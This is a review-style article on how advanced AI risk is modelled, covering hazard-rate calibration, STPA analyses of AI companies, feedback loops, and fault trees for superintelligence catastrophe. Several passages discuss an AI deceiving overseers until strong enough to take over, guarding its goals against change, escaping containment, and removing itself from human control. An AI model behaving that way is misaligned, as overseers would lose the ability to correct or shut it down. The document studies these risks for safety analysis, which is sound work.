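# Computational modelling, agent-based simulation and systems analysis in the study of advanced AI risk

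## What a model of AI risk is, and what it can be asked

Researchers model advanced AI risk to work out how highly capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, how likely that is, and which measures would help. Such catastrophes include an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and attacks with biological or cyber weapons that AI helped to build. Most of the methods come from older fields. Nuclear and aerospace engineers had long used diagrams that break an accident down into its causes, and economists had equations for environmental disasters whose probability depends on what a planner does. Social scientists contributed agent-based simulation, in which individual actors follow rules and the overall outcome emerges from their interaction. Systems analysis, the study of how people, organisations and machines interact to produce an outcome, often needs no computer.

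### An event with no past cases

An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting last year's fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines as estimating the probability of an event that is possible but absent from the available data. One example is estimating the risk of a fatality on an airline that has never had one.

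The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same small p every month, the chance of n months in a row without one would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5 percent as long as p is below about 3/n. The four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 make 48 months, so by that standard they rule out only a monthly chance above roughly 6 percent, which would mean better-than-even odds of catastrophe every year. The calculation also assumes the same risk every month, but the concern is about systems far more capable than those of 2022.

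*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) distinguishes frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which measures a state of knowledge. It defines the probability scale using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has in drawing number 632 or lower, and the same person can then apply that scale to a horse race or a reactor accident. On this view, probability is needed when data are lacking. Because it measures a state of knowledge, two people with different information can reasonably put different probabilities into the same AI risk model.

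Models can do more than record such beliefs when an event has never occurred but closely related events are well observed. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events that Have Never Occurred*, considered the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election. No election has ended that way, but many have produced vote margins, and a forecasting model can use those margins to estimate the probability of a tie. AI risk has fewer related events to draw on. Touzet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that historical data are lacking for the steps of a scenario as well as for its final outcome, and that tests in close to real-world conditions are intractable.

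### A small model, taken apart

A model is a simplified, explicit description of a system from which one can work out consequences. The smallest useful model of a catastrophe contains one number, the hazard rate λ: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over a year this accumulates to 0.12, but the probability of catastrophe is slightly lower, because an irreversible catastrophe in March cannot happen again in June. To find it, cut the year into many short intervals of length dt. The world survives each one with probability 1 − λdt, and the product of all these factors approaches e^(−0.12), or 0.887, as the intervals shrink. The remainder, about 11 percent, is the probability of catastrophe. For a hazard that changes over time the formula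 is

P = 1 − exp(−∫λ(t) dt),

where the integral is the hazard accumulated over the whole period. A hazard that climbs steadily from zero to 0.02 a month also accumulates 0.12 in a year and gives the same 11 percent, but three quarters of the danger then falls in the last six months. A safety measure that takes half a year to set up would miss half the danger in the constant case and only a quarter of it in the rising one.

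Hazard rates already appear in policy proposals. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a forecasting group's tentative ideas for regulation, includes a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that cap would together accumulate a hazard of 0.36 over a year, which corresponds to a 30 percent chance of catastrophe.

In the example, 0.01 is a parameter, a number the modeller must supply. Now suppose that safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which lowers the hazard to 0.01 × e^(−S). S is a state variable, a quantity the model tracks as it changes. The rule by which research adds to knowledge and knowledge lowers the hazard is a mechanism. If S grows by 0.086 a month, each month of research reduces all later hazard by about 8 percent. The year's accumulated hazard is then 0.075 instead of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe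 is 7 percent instead of 11 percent.

Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Gan obtained the figure of 0.086 by calibration, which means choosing parameter values so that the model reproduces given data or assumed targets. The targets were two judgments by the AI Futures Project. It put the chance of AI takeover at 75 percent during a full-speed takeoff, the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to dominating top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. These chances correspond to accumulated hazards of 1.386 and 0.511. Gan represented the assessors and the cap as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues, and solved for the monthly growth of knowledge that would lower the hazard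 from the first target to the second. At 0.086, the knowledge gained in a year reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

So the parameter rests on two judgments and a stand-in. The AI Futures Project offered its percentages "for the sake of example", and Gan writes that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates". *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calibrates a hazard in much the same way, and includes a table that separates imposed targets, assumed inputs, fitted parameters and model implications. Readers should sort the numbers in any paper in this field like this, because it is easy to mistake a fitted parameter printed to five decimal places for a measurement.

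Calibration is also easy to mistake for validation, which means checking whether a model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Gan's model yields 75 percent at full speed because Gan calibrated it to, so the match is not evidence that the model is right. Such evidence is hard to find for an unprecedented event.

Uncertainty about parameters is easier to handle. Suppose an analyst will say only that the monthly hazard lies between 0.001 and 0.1, with equal weight on each factor of ten. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. In this case, half the runs give a yearly risk below 11 percent, and one in twenty gives more than 60 percent. The average is about 20 percent, well above the median, because a few high draws pull it up. Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see which of them affect the result most. Moving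 the hazard from the bottom of its range to the top raises the yearly risk from 1 to 70 percent, whereas adding the safety research lowered it only from 11 to 7. The spread of results depends on the range the analyst chose, so it is unreliable if that range is poorly chosen.

### Five questions

Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They defined risk as the set of triplets of scenario, probability and damage. Researchers studying advanced AI ask these questions too, along with others about speed, behaviour and policy. It helps to separate five of them, because each needs a different kind of model.

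To identify what could go wrong, systems analysts map a system, its controls and the ways the controls can fail. This produces a list of scenarios without probabilities. A critic can always object that the list leaves out the dangerous scenario. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category for all unlisted scenarios and asking what probability to assign it, given that none of them has happened so far. This at least brings unlisted scenarios into the calculation, though for AI there is little evidence about them.

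*How likely is it?* The usual tools are probability trees, such as Barrett and Baum's 2017 fault tree for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives each scenario three kinds of parameter: how often someone or something starts the sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. These can be multiplied into a single number, but Kaplan and Garrick wanted the whole curve of probability against damage, because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product.

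*How fast could events move?* Models that address this question centre on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. They show how events unfold over time. In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months, but the leading lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Anyone planning to react once the danger becomes visible needs to know about this acceleration, which a single probability for the whole period would not show.

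*How will actors respond?* Game theory and agent-based simulation are suited to this question. Gan's model does not address it, because it assumes that the lab obeys the rule and replaces the rival with a fixed deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes the rival. In one of its variants, a leading and a following developer both keep to a 36-month pause, and a 10.3 percent chance of global catastrophe remains. The follower, whose safety research is slower, accounts for 8.9 percentage points of that. Bringing its safety research up to the leader's level cuts the total to 1.5 percent. A model with a single lab could not have shown that most of the risk came from the follower. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more broadly that companies adapt to regulation, often by moving a harm to where regulators are not looking, and that simulation can reveal such responses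 before a rule takes effect.

*Which policy does better?* Answering this means running the same model under several rules. Under one rule that Gan studies, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops at the original pace while spare capacity still goes to safety. Even at the lowest research productivity for which the rule's guarantees hold, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The comparison depends on the answers to all the earlier questions, including the 75 percent figure, which is an assumption of the model.

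### Surveys, scenarios, tests and exercises

People who think about AI risk may be unable to avoid modelling it. *Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one, with hidden assumptions and untested consistency. The choice is whether to write the model down. Once someone has, others can replicate the result, change an assumption and see what happens.

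An expert survey collects the outputs of many implicit models. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a probability of 5 to 10 percent, and a group of forecasters, Samotsvety, that put misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent. Such figures do not show which step of the argument a respondent at 5 percent and one at 75 percent disagree about. An explicit model can show this, but it is not fully separate from a survey, because modellers often set their parameters by asking experts.

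Written scenarios, by contrast, show a path in detail but usually without a probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) tries to combine narrative scenarios with a model of how often harmful events occur and how large the loss from each one is. One reason to add numbers is that they make it easier to learn from mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast containing the word "significantly" is much harder to falsify than one containing a figure. This holds better for the steps of a scenario, such as the rate at which attackers succeed, than for its final outcome, because a year in which that outcome doesn't occur is compatible with both an 11 percent risk and a risk of zero.

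Tests of AI systems measure what those systems can do. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a capability is a source of risk rather than a risk in itself, because harm also depends on who uses the system, the target and the defences in place. A high score on a hacking test is therefore an input to a risk model. In role-playing exercises, people act as governments and companies and make decisions as events unfold. These exercises can reveal moves that no modeller thought of, but each session produces only one sequence of events, and researchers cannot rerun it a thousand times with a single assumption changed.

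### What a model is for

Epstein listed sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, including guiding data collection, bracketing the plausible outcomes and revealing trade-offs. Four purposes matter most for AI risk, and each sets a different standard for a model. A predictive model must correctly predict facts its maker did not know. An explanatory model must show how certain causes could produce an observed outcome. Epstein noted that plate tectonics explains earthquakes in this way, although it can't be used to predict when the next one will strike. An exploratory model shows what follows from a set of assumptions, whether or not they are true. A model for comparing options must rank them correctly, which it can do even if its absolute numbers are wrong.

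Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, is a successful exploration. It showed that neighbourhoods can separate sharply even if residents want only about 30 percent of their neighbours to be like themselves. This refuted the belief that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice, but it did not establish what had caused segregation in any actual city. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) described the graphs from its world model as indications of how the system tends to behave, but many readers took them for forecasts, and critics then attacked them as failed forecasts.

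Gan's model is worthless as a prediction of catastrophe, because the 75 percent risk at full speed is an input, but it is still useful for studying how productive safety research needs to be. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, tightening the hazard cap to match, and the minimum productivity needed to stay under the cap and meet the deadline did not change. A reader who thinks 75 percent is absurd can therefore still use that result, but would have to reject it if safety knowledge gained on early systems did little to protect later ones, because the model depends on that transfer.

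### The 2021 review

Explicit models of this kind were once rare. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) reviewed the peer-reviewed literature on AGI, defined as AI with human-level intelligence or above. They searched three databases in August 2020, which returned 136 records, and had 16 eligible articles after screening these and checking bibliographies. Eight were philosophical discussions. Five used modelling: a fault tree with influence diagrams, a risk model built on expert judgment, a Bayesian model, a model of a contest between developers, and equations for the spread of technology and for predators and prey. Two assessed existing standards and laws, and one was a survey. The review excluded conference papers, preprints and books, where much of this field publishes, so the count understates what existed. McLean and colleagues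 called for more research using computational modelling, systems analysis and formal risk assessment.

Researchers have since begun modelling AI risk, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what good modelling looks like. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act nevertheless calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods.

McLean and colleagues' second complaint, which has proved harder to meet, was that only three of the 16 articles described what the AGI in question does. The rest discussed a generic system with no stated capabilities, goals or tasks. Most formal methods of risk assessment require at least a description of tasks and goals, and the best also require a description of the surrounding system. Such descriptions are hard to write for a general-purpose AI, because it has no fixed list of tasks and nobody can list in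 advance all the ways it might fail. But an analyst can still describe a particular deployment by specifying which AI is used, in which organisation, with what permissions and under whose supervision.

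## How systems analysis finds the ways a system can fail

Once analysts have described a deployment in this way, they can look for how it might fail. Engineers traditionally divide a system into components, list how each could fail, and strengthen or duplicate the weak ones. Systems analysis instead rests on the claim that an accident can arise from the way people, organisations and machines interact, even when every part works as designed.

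NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 without any component failing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that sensors on the landing legs were meant to signal touchdown, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also set off a false signal. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less costly example from Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device also disabled cars being carried on ferries, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

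Studying a system's parts separately is sound if they act independently, behave the same alone as together, and form no feedback loops, which are chains of cause and effect that circle back to strengthen or weaken whatever started them. Leveson and Thomas accept that older electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. An AI company does not meet them, because a model that is harmless in a test may do damage once customers connect it to their email and bank accounts, and staff may check its work less carefully after a month without errors.

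### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something must keep the system within limits and needs accurate information to do so. The analysis has four steps, illustrated here with an imaginary company deciding whether to release a new AI model.

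The analysts first name the losses that stakeholders want to avoid. Suppose these are deaths in an attack that the model helped someone carry out, and the company losing the ability to correct or withdraw the model. The analysts then identify hazards, which STPA defines as system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. The company controls what it offers its customers but not whether a would-be poisoner is among them, so one hazard is public access to a model whose abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always match the abilities of the model on offer.

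The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls whom, with orders pointing down and feedback pointing up. At the top of this company, executives set the launch date and appoint a release committee. The committee can approve, restrict or withdraw the model, and engineers carry out its orders by opening access and running filters. Test results from the safety team and reports of misuse travel back up. Just drawing the diagram can expose a flaw, such as a committee that can withdraw a model but never receives reports of misuse. A downward arrow means that someone can give an order, but the analysts do not assume that anyone will obey it.

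In the third step, they look for circumstances in which each order would create a hazard. This can happen in four ways.

| What is wrong with the order | Example from the release |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The committee leaves access open after learning that customers are obtaining instructions for a nerve agent |
| It is wrong in the circumstances | The committee approves the release although engineers designed the filters for a weaker model |
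| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The committee approves the release before the safety team has finished testing |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The company monitors use closely at launch but stops after one quiet month |

Each entry has to include the circumstances, because approving a release is not dangerous in itself. The fourth problem can arise only with actions that continue over time, such as monitoring.

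Finally, the analysts trace causes. To explain the approval of a model with inadequate filters, they follow Leveson and Thomas in examining what the controller, here the committee, believed and why. Perhaps the safety team tested the March version and correctly reported that its filters were adequate, the engineers kept training the model until May, and the committee assumed that the report described the May version. An investigator looking for a failed component would not find one, because the testers did what the company asked, the engineers improved the product, and the committee followed its rule of approving any model with a clean report.

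A sound order can also fail to take effect. The committee may restrict the model promptly, but a cloud provider that resells access may never receive the instruction. Each scenario leads to a requirement. Further training must cancel an approval, and resellers must confirm that they have applied a restriction. The analysis produces a list of these scenarios and requirements.

### Applications to AI companies

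Researchers have recently begun applying the method to the most capable current AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI company whose own engineers work with an AI coding agent. It based its description of the company on published safety frameworks, technical reports and laws.

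They first analysed the published frameworks as a description of who controls whom. The frameworks describe the technical layer, including access controls, monitoring and code review, fairly well, but they describe the layer above it less well. They name someone with the authority to widen a deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it. They also name nobody responsible for reporting incidents, assessing catastrophic risk, or updating the policies that the technical controls enforce. Companies may well have such people, so these gaps in the public record do not prove that anything is missing inside the companies. But some of the unassigned tasks are legal duties in California, and outsiders should be able to check who performs them.

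In the STPA, one unsafe action was a shutdown order that reached an agent after the harm was done. The order could be late because the warning sat in a queue, or because staff saw the problem but had to wait for the organisation's decision procedure. Testing the model would not reveal either cause, since both lie in the company rather than the model.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way of studying how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result. Carlucci and colleagues use it to describe a gradual drift in which staff grant exceptions to the permission rules, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of AI-written code grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control. Safeguards that looked independent then begin to miss the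 same problems. Three checks that each miss one problem in ten would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if they all missed the same problems.

Carlucci and colleagues had no internal data and did not confirm that this drift is happening at any company. They suggest measurements that would reveal it, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, and the time between an alert and someone acting on it. An auditor with access to a company could take these measurements, which makes the drift hypothesis easier to test than most claims about AI catastrophe.

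### Feedback loops and structural risk

Causal loop diagrams represent drift better than a diagram of orders and reports, which leaves out how the strength of each connection changes over the years. The analyst writes down quantities that can rise or fall and connects them with arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the second quantity moves in the same direction as the first, and a minus sign means that it moves in the opposite direction. A loop with an even number of minus signs, or none, is reinforcing, which means that a change in any quantity feeds back to amplify itself. A loop with an odd number is balancing, which means that the feedback opposes the original change.

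Humans could gradually lose influence over institutions without anyone seizing power. Officials would hand over one decision after another to AI until people could no longer steer the organisation. For example, as an agency that decides who receives disability benefits delegates more cases to AI, its staff get less practice and their skill declines (minus). As their skill declines, managers delegate more (minus). The two minus signs make this a reinforcing loop.

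There is also a balancing loop. More delegation leads to more AI mistakes that people notice (plus), which raises public pressure for human decisions (plus), and that pressure reduces delegation (minus). If this loop is strong enough, the agency settles at a mix of human and automated decisions.

The two loops are connected because noticing a mistake takes skill. Adding a plus arrow from staff skill to noticed mistakes creates a third loop, in which delegation lowers skill, fewer mistakes are noticed, public pressure fades, and delegation rises further. This loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs, even though it runs through the same public pressure that was supposed to restore human control. A drop in complaints could then mean either that the AI has improved or that the agency has lost the ability to check it. One remedy is to have staff decide a random sample of cases without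 AI, which preserves their skill and provides human decisions to compare with the AI's.

The signs in the diagram do not show which loop will dominate, or whether that will take two years or thirty. Finding out requires equations and measured rates. Each arrow is also a causal claim that may be false. For example, managers who see skill declining might pay for training instead of delegating more, which would make the first loop balancing rather than reinforcing.

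Structural risks are dangers that come from how AI changes the relations between people and institutions. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) draws on research into complex systems to argue that the rapid spread of AI can produce harmful dynamics across society without a malfunction or a malicious user. Examples include declining trust, growing inequalities of power and people losing the ability to make their own decisions. Kilian also argues that social structures shape these risks, which in turn become part of the structures. Paz similarly argues that discrimination or exclusion can result from the combination of a model, its data, an institution's incentives and users' behaviour, even when none of these would be a problem alone.

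This work widens the search to cases like the benefits agency, which an inquiry limited to accidents and misuse would never examine. But it is mostly conceptual. Paz presents an argument without data, and listing possible dynamics does not show that any of them is under way. Structural accounts are also hard to refute, since almost any social change can be drawn as a feedback loop. They become more useful when someone specifies a causal link and measures it, for example by testing whether caseworkers who use AI for a year become worse at spotting its errors.

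AcciMap is another way to connect causes in different organisations. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen introduced it in the 1990s. Investigators divide a page into levels, typically with government at the top, then regulators, the company, its managers, its staff and, at the bottom, the physical events. They place each decision or condition that contributed to an accident at its level and draw arrows from causes to effects. If the imaginary company's model had helped in a poisoning, the bottom level would show the attack and the level above it would show the outdated test report. Higher levels might show a launch date chosen to beat a competitor and a regulator with no staff able to check the tests. Drawing the map discourages investigators from stopping at the last person who made a mistake. AcciMap is mainly used after an accident, so for AI it is better suited to studying past incidents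 than to anticipating a catastrophe.

### Imagined AGI systems

A group of human-factors researchers, who study how people and technology work together, has tried to analyse AI systems that do not yet exist. Salmon's *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* considered fifteen categories of human-factors methods, using a fictional AGI called Prometheus as the test case. It concluded that all fifteen could contribute to the design of AGI, though some methods would need extending.

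The most detailed of these studies, *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023), examines a hypothetical AGI named MILTON that manages road transport in one Australian state around 2050. The government owns it, a team of technicians monitors it, and its goals are safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. The researchers based their description of the system partly on a control-structure model of today's Australian roads. *Managing the risks associated with technological disruption in the road transport system* (Read, McLean and colleagues) had used that kind of model to find gaps in how Australia controls new transport technology.

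McLean and colleagues then drew three networks, one of 5 main tasks, one of 33 actors ranging from cyclists to social media, and one of 41 kinds of information that the tasks and actors need. They systematically broke the connections and worked out what would happen if a given piece of information did not get through. For example, if MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers, the controllers cannot check the plans against MILTON's goals and may lose control.

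This procedure identified 363 risks. Of these, 183 affected safety and 132 affected efficiency, with some counted in both categories. Twenty-one involved MILTON removing itself from human control. Another 73 could damage its relations with the public, whose distrust might lead the government to shut it down. McLean and colleagues say earlier research on AGI risk had not identified this problem. They found it because they had described a particular job in which the AGI depends on public cooperation.

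The total of 363 risks depends on how finely the researchers divided the tasks and information. A more detailed diagram would have yielded more risks, so the total does not measure danger. The procedure covers only information that fails to arrive, whereas STPA analysts also look for information that is wrong or late, and for orders that do harm even when everyone receives them. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions among actors other than MILTON, and these could produce further risks. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the results.

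The group has also studied an imaginary combat drone controlled by an AGI. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues sorted the drone's risks into five categories: poor performance, goals that conflict with human ones, superintelligence, excessive control and the weakening of human abilities. They judged that existing defence design procedures could handle most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management had never dealt with conflicting goals or superintelligence. In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon and McLean likewise found that the most critical risks come from an AGI that pursues its goals at the expense of other values or becomes too intelligent for people to manage. This restates the central claim of systems analysis, since such a machine could do great harm while working perfectly. But both worries were already common in writing about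 AGI, and researchers who know that literature may find them in any system they imagine. The analysis is more informative about the specific points where control could break down.

### How far to trust the results

All these methods need a description of tasks, goals and controls. Most of the articles in the 2021 review by McLean and colleagues lacked one, so the road and drone studies each invented a system to describe. If AGI arrives as a service that millions of people use for everything, an analysis of a system that manages roads for a government may have little bearing on it.

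Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts should start before the details exist. The analysis needs only one controller, one order and one controlled process, and early results can then shape the design. This works well for systems that someone designs piece by piece. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, so the reply applies better to the organisation around the model. A company can decide who may withdraw a model long before it knows what the model can do.

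No one can prove that the resulting list is complete, either. Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but this applies only to the orders that appear in the diagram. If the analysts forget the cloud provider that resells the model, they will not examine the instructions it should receive. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. That helps with the last step of the analysis but cannot guarantee that the diagram is right. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, whose purpose is to expose such judgments to inspection.

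Defenders of STPA also argue that the alternatives are worse. According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison so far STPA has found all the causes that older methods found, along with many others, at lower cost. They also report that in some cases an accident had already happened without the analysts knowing, and only STPA identified its cause. This is impressive if it holds up, but the claim comes from the method's developer and her co-author. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, which applies STPA to a robot that helps people dress, warns that analysts must adapt the method to each task and should expect to assess more variables than with traditional methods. The extra variables take time to check, and some may not matter.

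*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains that STPA ends in scenarios that someone must assess and mitigate, whereas a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of events that could cause an accident) can include the probability of each failure. Leveson and Thomas do not consider the lack of probabilities a great loss, because software and people do not fail at random the way worn parts do. They cite an aircraft battery manufacturer that expected a cell to vent hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

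A company with 50 scenarios and the staff to fix ten has to choose among them, even though a bad estimate of their likelihood can be worse than none. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking scenarios by the losses they lead to. This helps little if 30 of the 50 end in the same catastrophe, because the company also needs some idea of which are more likely. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because the public record contains no data on how often the underlying problems occur. They left the ranking to people inside the companies.

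## Fault trees and other models of how likely a catastrophe is

Analysts usually judge which of a company's scenarios are more likely by breaking each one into smaller events, estimating the probability of each event, and combining the estimates. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Meltdowns were too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past cases, but pumps and valves failed often enough for engineers to know their failure rates. AI researchers who use the method seldom have such rates for the events in their scenarios.

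### Gates and shared weaknesses

A fault tree puts an accident at the top and uses gates to connect it to the events below that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, the probability for an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and the probability for an OR gate is one minus the probability that none of them happens. Two independent events with a probability of 10 percent each give 1 percent through an AND gate and 19 percent through an OR gate.

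The imaginary company whose AI model might help a poisoner has three safeguards: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and a team that closes suspicious accounts. An attacker needs all three to fail. If each fails in 10 percent of attempts, and the failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a thousand attempts.

Now suppose that in 5 percent of attempts the attacker has a stolen copy of the model and has trained it to stop refusing. The filter and the team can't stop this attack, because the copy runs on the attacker's own computers. The tree now needs an OR gate at the top, since either a theft or three separate failures would let the attacker succeed. The probability becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or 5.1 percent, which is about fifty times higher than before. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event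 defeats several safeguards at once. This changes what the company should spend money on, because halving the failure rate of every safeguard would only lower the total from 5.1 to 5.0 percent, while halving the number of thefts would lower it to 2.6 percent.

A fault tree is useful even without probabilities, because analysts can read off its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. In this tree, they are the theft alone and the three failures together. A cut set with only one event deserves attention even if nobody can estimate its probability.

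An event tree runs forwards instead, from a starting event through a series of branches to the possible outcomes. Suppose the safeguards have failed and the poisoner has the instructions. If the company notices in 70 percent of cases, and the police then stop the attack 80 percent of the time, they stop 56 percent of attacks and the other 44 percent go ahead. When this is attached to the fault tree, about 5 percent of attempts still end in an attack, because theft accounts for nearly all the failures and the company can't notice anything that happens on a stolen copy. Multiplying the fault tree's 5.1 percent by 0.44 would give 2.2 percent, but that wrongly applies the 70 percent detection rate to stolen copies.

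A Bayesian network avoids this mistake by including the theft only once, with arrows to everything it affects. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from evidence. If investigators learn only that an attacker got past the filter, the chance that a stolen copy was involved rises from 5 to 34 percent. The chance that the other two safeguards also failed is 35 percent, compared with 1 percent if the safeguards failed independently.

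The tables grow quickly, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly represent the benefits agency whose staff lose skill as they delegate more to AI. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with decisions added. The company could include a box for spending on security, draw an arrow from it to the theft, and compare the risk at different levels of spending.

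### A tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016; journal publication 2017) uses fault trees and influence diagrams to model one kind of AI catastrophe. In this scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve its own hardware or software. It creates successively more intelligent AIs until one is far more intelligent than humans in all respects, gains the means to dominate the world and uses them to cause a global catastrophe.

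An AND gate connects the catastrophe to six conditions:

- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Someone builds a seed AI that can do so.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these conditions prevents the catastrophe. The lower layers show how each condition could come about. For example, a seed AI could have a new design or emulate a whole human brain. Emulation requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the result. Barrett and Baum also added decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky research. Each decision has a separate arrow to every event it could affect, because a review board might easily find a large dedicated project but miss an AI that emerged from existing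 computer networks.

Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities, and in some places they did not know which gate to use. They marked these gates "AND/OR?". For example, four safety measures could be built into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay the same as it improves. Any one of them might be enough, or the AI might need all four, since safe goals are little use if they change later. Choosing the wrong gate can make the result badly wrong even if the probability of each failure is estimated well. Suppose each measure fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the chance of failure is below 1 percent. If the AI needs all four, it is 76 percent.

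Modellers can also easily choose the wrong gate. Containment in this model has two parts, limits on self-improvement and restrictions on the finished superintelligence. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if one part "or" the other fails, but their next sentence describes a case in which both have failed. If each part independently fails half the time, containment fails 75 percent of the time with an OR gate and 25 percent with an AND gate.

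The companion paper *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) used the tree to study a disagreement between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. It matched three of their disputes to three of the six conditions and set the probabilities of the other three to 1.

The first dispute affects containment. Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI pretends to share human values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks that an AI of middling intelligence would find it too hard to keep up the deception, and that people would notice its bad values in time to reprogram it or shut it down. Another dispute is about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Bostrom points out that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, are easier to program than human values.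 Goertzel cites Kaj Sotala's argument that AI is getting better at learning complicated things, and that human values may be only somewhat harder to learn than other concepts.

Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about what happens if people fail to instil good values. Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, which could be acceptable to humans, but he concedes that these values might permit things people would find abhorrent. Baum and colleagues note that if Goertzel is right, an AI that started with good values could drift towards bad ones. The fault tree has no path for this, because it includes a catastrophe only if people have tried and failed to make the AI's goals safe.

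The quantitative part of the paper is illustrative, and its authors do not claim to have justified the probabilities rigorously. They found that the differences between the two experts greatly affect the estimated risk. They also found that the best strength of confinement (restrictions on what an AI can do to the outside world) depends on the balance between people's ability to evaluate an AI's values and their ability to create good ones.

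Anyone who combines such views has to decide whether to average them before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert gives each of the three conditions a 90 percent chance and another gives each 30 percent. Multiplying each expert's numbers and then averaging the results gives 38 percent. Averaging the experts' numbers for each condition and then multiplying gives 22 percent. The second result is lower because that method ignores that someone who is pessimistic about one condition tends to be pessimistic about the others.

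### From a map of disagreements to a single number

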